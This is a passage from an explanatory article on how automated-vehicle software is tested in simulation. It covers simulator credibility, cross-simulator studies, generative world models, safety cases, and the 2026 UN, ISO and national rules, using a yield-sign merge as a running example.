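The stopped school buses described earlier may be a real example. Waymo has said it is confident that its vehicles perform better around them than human drivers do. Koopman disputes this and writes that the available data suggest Waymo's vehicles are perhaps ten times worse, though he doesn't show the calculation.

### Why braking models do not settle a merge

In the three situations that Regulation No. 157 covers, something ahead creates the danger and the simulated driver only has to brake. But at the yield sign, the vehicle under test decides when to enter the other car's path. A model of when to brake can't be used to judge whether a seven-second gap is large enough to pull out.

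A benchmark based only on collisions also misses two faults described earlier: waiting at the sign indefinitely and forcing other drivers to brake hard. It may also have no single correct action to compare with, since either driver in the two-car game could go first.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, make a similar criticism of current tests. Their example is a vehicle that parks across two spaces, which is safe but not competent. They list ten qualities of a careful and competent driver, including anticipation, patience, communication and coordination. For each driving skill, a tester would choose measurements that reflect these qualities and set thresholds using data from good driving. The tester would then combine the results into a score.

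The proposal covers much more of driving than a braking model does, but Reddy and colleagues had not yet demonstrated it in simulation. A combined score could also hide a serious weakness, just as an average crash rate can, unless the tester sets a minimum for each skill. Braking models give every manufacturer the same precise test, so a regulator could keep them for emergencies and add separate criteria for junctions.

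At the yield sign, such criteria might include the smallest gap the vehicle accepts, how hard it makes the approaching driver brake, and how long it waits despite a suitable gap. Recordings of human drivers can supply typical values for all three. Someone still has to decide which drivers were careful, because a driver who regularly forces others to brake may have no crashes on record.

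## Whether the simulator can be trusted, and how approval rules use its results

A test can have a well-chosen scenario, realistic road users and a sensible pass criterion, and still give the wrong result because the simulated car accelerates too fast. A simulator is credible if there are documented grounds for trusting its results for a stated use. The use has to be stated because a simulator that accurately predicts the gap between two cars on a dry road may be useless for testing whether a camera can see a pedestrian in fog.

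### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers establish a simulator's credibility in three ways. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements of real vehicles and sensors. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the results could still be.

In the running example, the vehicle pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s², in front of a car that is 70 m from the merge point and travelling at 50 km/h. The gap between them shrinks to 6.8 m, so the vehicle passes a test that requires at least 5 m.

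A simulator calculates this merge in small time steps. A simple program assumes that the vehicle keeps the same speed throughout each step, so an accelerating vehicle falls slightly behind its correct position. With steps of 0.1 s, the program gives a smallest gap of 6.1 m instead of the correct 6.8 m. With steps of 0.5 s, it gives 3.3 m, and the vehicle fails. An engineer can find this error without a real car by comparing the result with the exact formula, or by halving the step to see whether the result changes.

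Correct code still gives the wrong gap if the real vehicle doesn't accelerate at 2 m/s², and only measurements can show whether it does. Suppose track measurements range from 1.9 to 2.1 m/s², depending on the load and the slope. The smallest gap is then between 4.2 and 9.1 m, so the simulation can't show whether the vehicle leaves 5 m. The tester can measure more precisely or require a larger margin. If the simulated gap were about 7.5 m, the vehicle would still leave 5 m at the lowest measured acceleration.

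### How an error in one part changes the verdict

Suppose the vehicle uses the faulty five-second rule from the section on scenarios and must leave a gap of at least 5 m. The approaching car travels at 50 km/h and starts 70 m away unless the table gives another distance. Each row of the table has one error, and in every row the vehicle passes in the simulator but fails on the road.

| Part | In the simulator | On the road | Simulated result | Real result |
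|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Accelerates at 2 m/s² | Accelerates at 1.8 m/s² | Gap of 6.8 m | Gap of 1.4 m |
| Timing | Sets off at once | Sets off 0.2 s later | Gap of 6.8 m | Gap of 4.0 m |
| Sensors | Car 68 m away, measured correctly | Same car, measured as 70 m away | Waits | Pulls out, gap of 4.8 m |
| Rendering | Dark car 65 m away, detected | Same car, not detected | Waits | Pulls out, gap of 1.8 m |

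Vehicle dynamics covers the motor, brakes, tyres and suspension. An acceleration just 4% below the assumed value is enough to change this verdict.

Timing errors are easy to overlook because a simulator can pause its world while the driving software calculates. Slow software then drives as well as fast software, although real traffic would keep moving. An overloaded test computer can also deliver images late and cause a failure that the car's own computer would have avoided.

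Sensor models determine the measurements the software receives, and rendering turns the simulated scene into camera images. These images can make perception easier or harder than it is in reality. A simulated car may stand out more clearly at dusk than a real one, but a neural network may also misinterpret an artificial-looking image of a scene it would interpret correctly in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues found both kinds of error in an experiment with a model car.

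Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that his employer, the simulator company rFpro, compared its simulated lighting, fog and overcast skies with theoretical data, and its camera model with both theoretical and experimental data. Agreement with theory shows that the program implements the optics correctly, but it is weaker evidence that a particular foggy road would look like the simulated one. London adds that a simulator's accuracy depends on how the user configures it, which makes it very hard to compare two products.

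### When simulators disagree

A developer can look for simulator errors without a real car by running the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. DAVE-2 and ViT steer from camera images alone, while TCP also receives a planned path. The roads had bends but no other traffic, and a network failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two simulators.

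A search program looked for difficult roads in one of three simulators. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times in each of the other two. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in every run, and on average 47% did.

MultiSim, a method for combining simulators, runs every test road in two simulators during its search for failures and favours roads on which they agree. An older method runs a separate search in each simulator, then repeats each one's tests in the other. After a check in a third simulator, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for the older method.

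Pairs of simulators did better than single simulators partly because of how the researchers counted valid failures. A failure found by a pair had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while a failure found by a single simulator had to recur in two others. For DAVE-2, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair, so the pair's main benefit was fewer false alarms. For TCP, two of the pairs found significantly more valid failures than single simulators.

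The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 25% for TCP, so a developer can't assume that a pair that worked well for one network will suit another.

The simulators differ in their physics, their images and the way they exchange data with the driving software. For example, BeamNG models how a car's body deforms, while the other two simulate it as rigid. Sorokin and colleagues treated all three as black boxes, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused a given disagreement. Repeating a test in the same simulator can also produce a different verdict.

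Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that they are right. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, so they may share errors, and the study included no real car. Favouring failures that the simulators agree on can also discard a real fault that only the most accurate one reproduces. The study rechecked only failures, but false passes matter more to a developer who wants to claim that a vehicle is safe. Disagreement between simulators is a good reason to try the test on a track.

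### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Traditional simulators draw their scenes from hand-built 3D models, while neural reconstruction builds the scene from a recorded drive. One common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from a slightly different position.

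Simulation from recorded drives works best close to the recorded path. Suppose the recording car waited at a yield sign, where a hedge hid part of the main road. If the vehicle under test moves two metres further forward to see past the hedge, the simulator has no data on that part of the road, and the image may break down. Waymo describes this problem for simulated routes that differ too much from the original drive.

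The AlpaSim challenge uses neural simulation to compare end-to-end driving systems and, unlike NAVSIM, is fully closed-loop. KE:SAI organises it with the chip company NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. Its two tracks use different collections of recorded driving, one of 1,700 hours and the other of 120 hours.

Teams submit their driving software, and the organisers run it on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. The score penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. The software must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, which makes it harder to win with a program too large or slow for a real car. Every team gets the same number of official attempts, so none can improve its score just by making more attempts than the others.

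Unpublished scenes prevent participants from tuning their software to the test, but errors in the simulator still affect every participant and could favour software that happens to cope well with the simulator's images. KE:SAI also has a research car, and running the same software in the car and in the simulator would help to measure these errors.

### Generated worlds

A generative world model learns from video to produce the next images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. At the yield sign, it would fill the space behind the hedge with something plausible, such as an empty road or an approaching car. Both could look realistic, but pulling out would be safe only on the empty road. The tester therefore has to specify where the other cars are.

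The Waymo World Model, which the company announced in February 2026, gives testers this kind of control. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions send the vehicle along a different route from the recorded one.
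- Scene layouts set the roads, the traffic lights and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- Text prompts change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. A more ordinary use is to replay a situation in which the vehicle yielded and check whether it could safely have gone first. The answer also depends on how realistically the simulated road users respond.

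Waymo acknowledges that long scenes, such as negotiating passage in a narrow lane, are difficult to simulate. The longer a simulation runs, the harder it is to compute and to keep its quality stable. This is a particular problem for interactive scenarios, where two drivers may need many seconds to settle who goes first. If the oncoming car gradually changed size or shifted between images, the final gap between the cars would be of little use as a measurement. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can run longer scenes with far less computing and still be highly realistic.

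Waymo's announcement contains videos but no measurements of accuracy, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the model's output with real sensor data. Waymo could make one from its existing recordings, because its cars record camera and lidar data together and its model can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. It could give the model only the camera images from a drive, compare the generated lidar data with the real data, and check whether its driving software detects the same objects and makes the same decisions with both.

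If nobody has recorded an event, a developer can't compare the generated sensor data with a real recording. The developer can still check parts of the data, such as whether the camera and lidar put an elephant at the same distance. The developer can also leave one kind of rare event, such as furniture falling off a lorry, out of the training data, then compare generated versions with real recordings. If the errors are much larger than for ordinary traffic, there is less reason to trust the model on stranger events. But these checks can't show what a real tornado would do to the sensors.

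Generated events are better for finding faults than for showing that a vehicle is safe. Engineers can examine a failure and decide whether its cause would exist on a real road, but a pass may only mean that the model made the event too easy.

### The safety case

Regulators increasingly ask developers to put such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of one for the yield sign might look like this, with invented numbers:

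- Claim: the vehicle joins main roads from yield signs without unreasonable risk.
- Argument: it pulls out only when it can keep at least 5 m from the approaching car.
- Evidence: the results of 20,000 simulated merges.
- Supporting claim: the simulator predicts the gap to within 1 m.
- Evidence: 60 merges on a track, with the measured and simulated gaps side by side.

An assessor can challenge each step. The track tests may all have taken place on dry asphalt, or the 20,000 merges may include too few fast cars. A gap of 5 m may be too small, as the RSS calculation suggested. The simulator's credibility supports only one part of the argument, but if that credibility is poor, the 20,000 results are very weak evidence.

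### The international rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for two sets of rules built around the safety case, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. The treaty behind the global regulation also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

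Neither set of rules took effect immediately. UN News reported in June that they would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to governments as a draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object before then.

The global regulation entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote. Twelve parties supported it, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It has no force in a country until that country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin this process, and has to give the UN its reasons in writing if it decides it can't adopt the rules.

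The rules cover the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, describes a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, with regular internal and external audits. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. A track test can mislead too, for example if the dummy car reflects radar differently from a real one.

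A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the models and programs connected to it. For the yield sign, a manufacturer might state that its toolchain predicts gaps on dry roads at up to 60 km/h but can't show whether a camera would detect a car at dusk. An assessor could then reject a claim about detection at dusk that relied on that toolchain.

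According to London, the draft also requires manufacturers to document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and to explain differences between simulated and real results. It expects the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk, but sets no fixed level of accuracy. London, whose company sells high-accuracy simulation, concludes that important safety decisions call for the most accurate simulation available. But a simple simulator with well-understood errors could provide better evidence than a detailed one that nobody has validated.

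Sidley writes that authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests rather than accept the manufacturer's results as they stand. According to a proposed explanation of the rules, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may choose confirmatory tests based on the safety case and the ODD, including tests of situations outside the ODD. They may run these tests in simulation if the toolchain is suitable.

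Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release. Consumer Reports (2026) describes a system of prompt notices about critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder, and the June amendment requires them to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. A developer could use these records to recreate an incident and check whether the simulator would have predicted it.

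Some details are still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the document that explains how to interpret the rules is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027, by which time Regulation No. 185 could already be in effect. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments.

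### A standard for judging simulators

The UN rules require credible test environments without prescribing a method for establishing this. ISO, the international standards body, published one in 2026 as ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists the three levels at which it qualifies a simulation environment. The yield sign shows what an assessor might check at each level:

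| Level | Question an assessor might ask |
|---|---|
| Performance | Do the simulated gaps match those measured on a track? |
| Development process | Did the team repeat the comparison after changing the tyre model? |
| Usage | Did the testers use the dry-road tyre model for tests in the rain? |

The last two levels matter because a good simulator can become inaccurate after an update or give misleading results when used for the wrong purpose. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but the standard doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

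ISO states that the document does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics. Developers still need to validate these separately, because two errors can cancel out in one scenario but not in another. Suppose a simulator's vehicle accelerates at 2.2 m/s² instead of 2, but sets off 0.32 s too late. In the merge at 50 km/h, the simulator still predicts the correct gap of 6.8 m. With the other car at 60 km/h and 84 m away, it predicts a gap of 0.6 m, but the real cars would touch.

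Generative simulators may need additional rules. Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, contributed to the standard. A policy manager there welcomed it but said he looked forward to it covering the latest simulation methods.

### How national rules differ

China has made its requirements a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026. It came out in August 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 肖's Yicai interview with Sifakis. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

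The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It includes criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This definition doesn't specify a careful driver, so a vehicle could meet it by being safer than the average driver.

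EU law also limits how many vehicles a manufacturer can register. The limit is 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to an extract on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. In March 2026 the Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026), but not for robotaxis.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN standard. The UK also voted for the global regulation in June.

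The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it did with the way Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses. The agency is now updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible topics include safety cases and testing methods, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

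Sifakis told Yicai that the American system relies on companies' own statistics and lacks clear rules for how they should prove safety. He thinks China's compliance tests may slow development but will be an advantage in the long term. He advises a Chinese robotaxi company, so he is not neutral, but Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has similar concerns about self-certification.

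### Flexible arguments or fixed tests

The UN rules are designed to leave much of the safety argument to the manufacturer. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). For example, the rules require that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical threshold.

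The best argument for this approach is that a fixed test covers only a few situations, which every manufacturer knows. A vehicle with the faulty five-second rule, for example, would pass a test that required a gap of 5 m with the other car 70 m away at 50 km/h. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to address the whole ODD and explain why the evidence is sufficient. Safety cases also suit very different vehicles, such as parking systems and robotaxis, which need different tests. Industry groups told the UN forum that this approach gives a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation.

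The best argument for fixed tests is that someone outside the company can check the result. In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims, the scenarios and the simulator, and an assessor has to notice what is missing. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also argued that comparing a vehicle with a hypothetical careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Sidley notes that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which also supports fixed tests.

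Consumer Reports would keep safety cases but have independent experts review them, and would require vehicles to meet enforceable standards as well. In its survey of American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver does, and another 20% somewhat supported it. A regulator could much more easily write a fixed test for detecting a pedestrian at a given distance than one for good judgement at a busy junction.

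Fixed criteria can also depend on disputed choices. For example, the two driver models in Regulation No. 157 lead to opposite verdicts on the same cut-in. Confirmatory tests combine some advantages of both approaches. The manufacturer can't tune the vehicle to the test if the assessor chooses the situations after reading the safety case, and the verdict is clear if the assessor sets the pass criteria in advance.

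But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, that simulator's errors also affect the test. The same problem arises when authorities replace physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations, a change UN experts are now discussing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have not yet agreed on the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty or the safety margins. In the example with uncertain acceleration, a regulator that wants a real gap of at least 5 m would have to require about 7.5 m in simulation, so the merge with a simulated gap of 6.8 m would fail.
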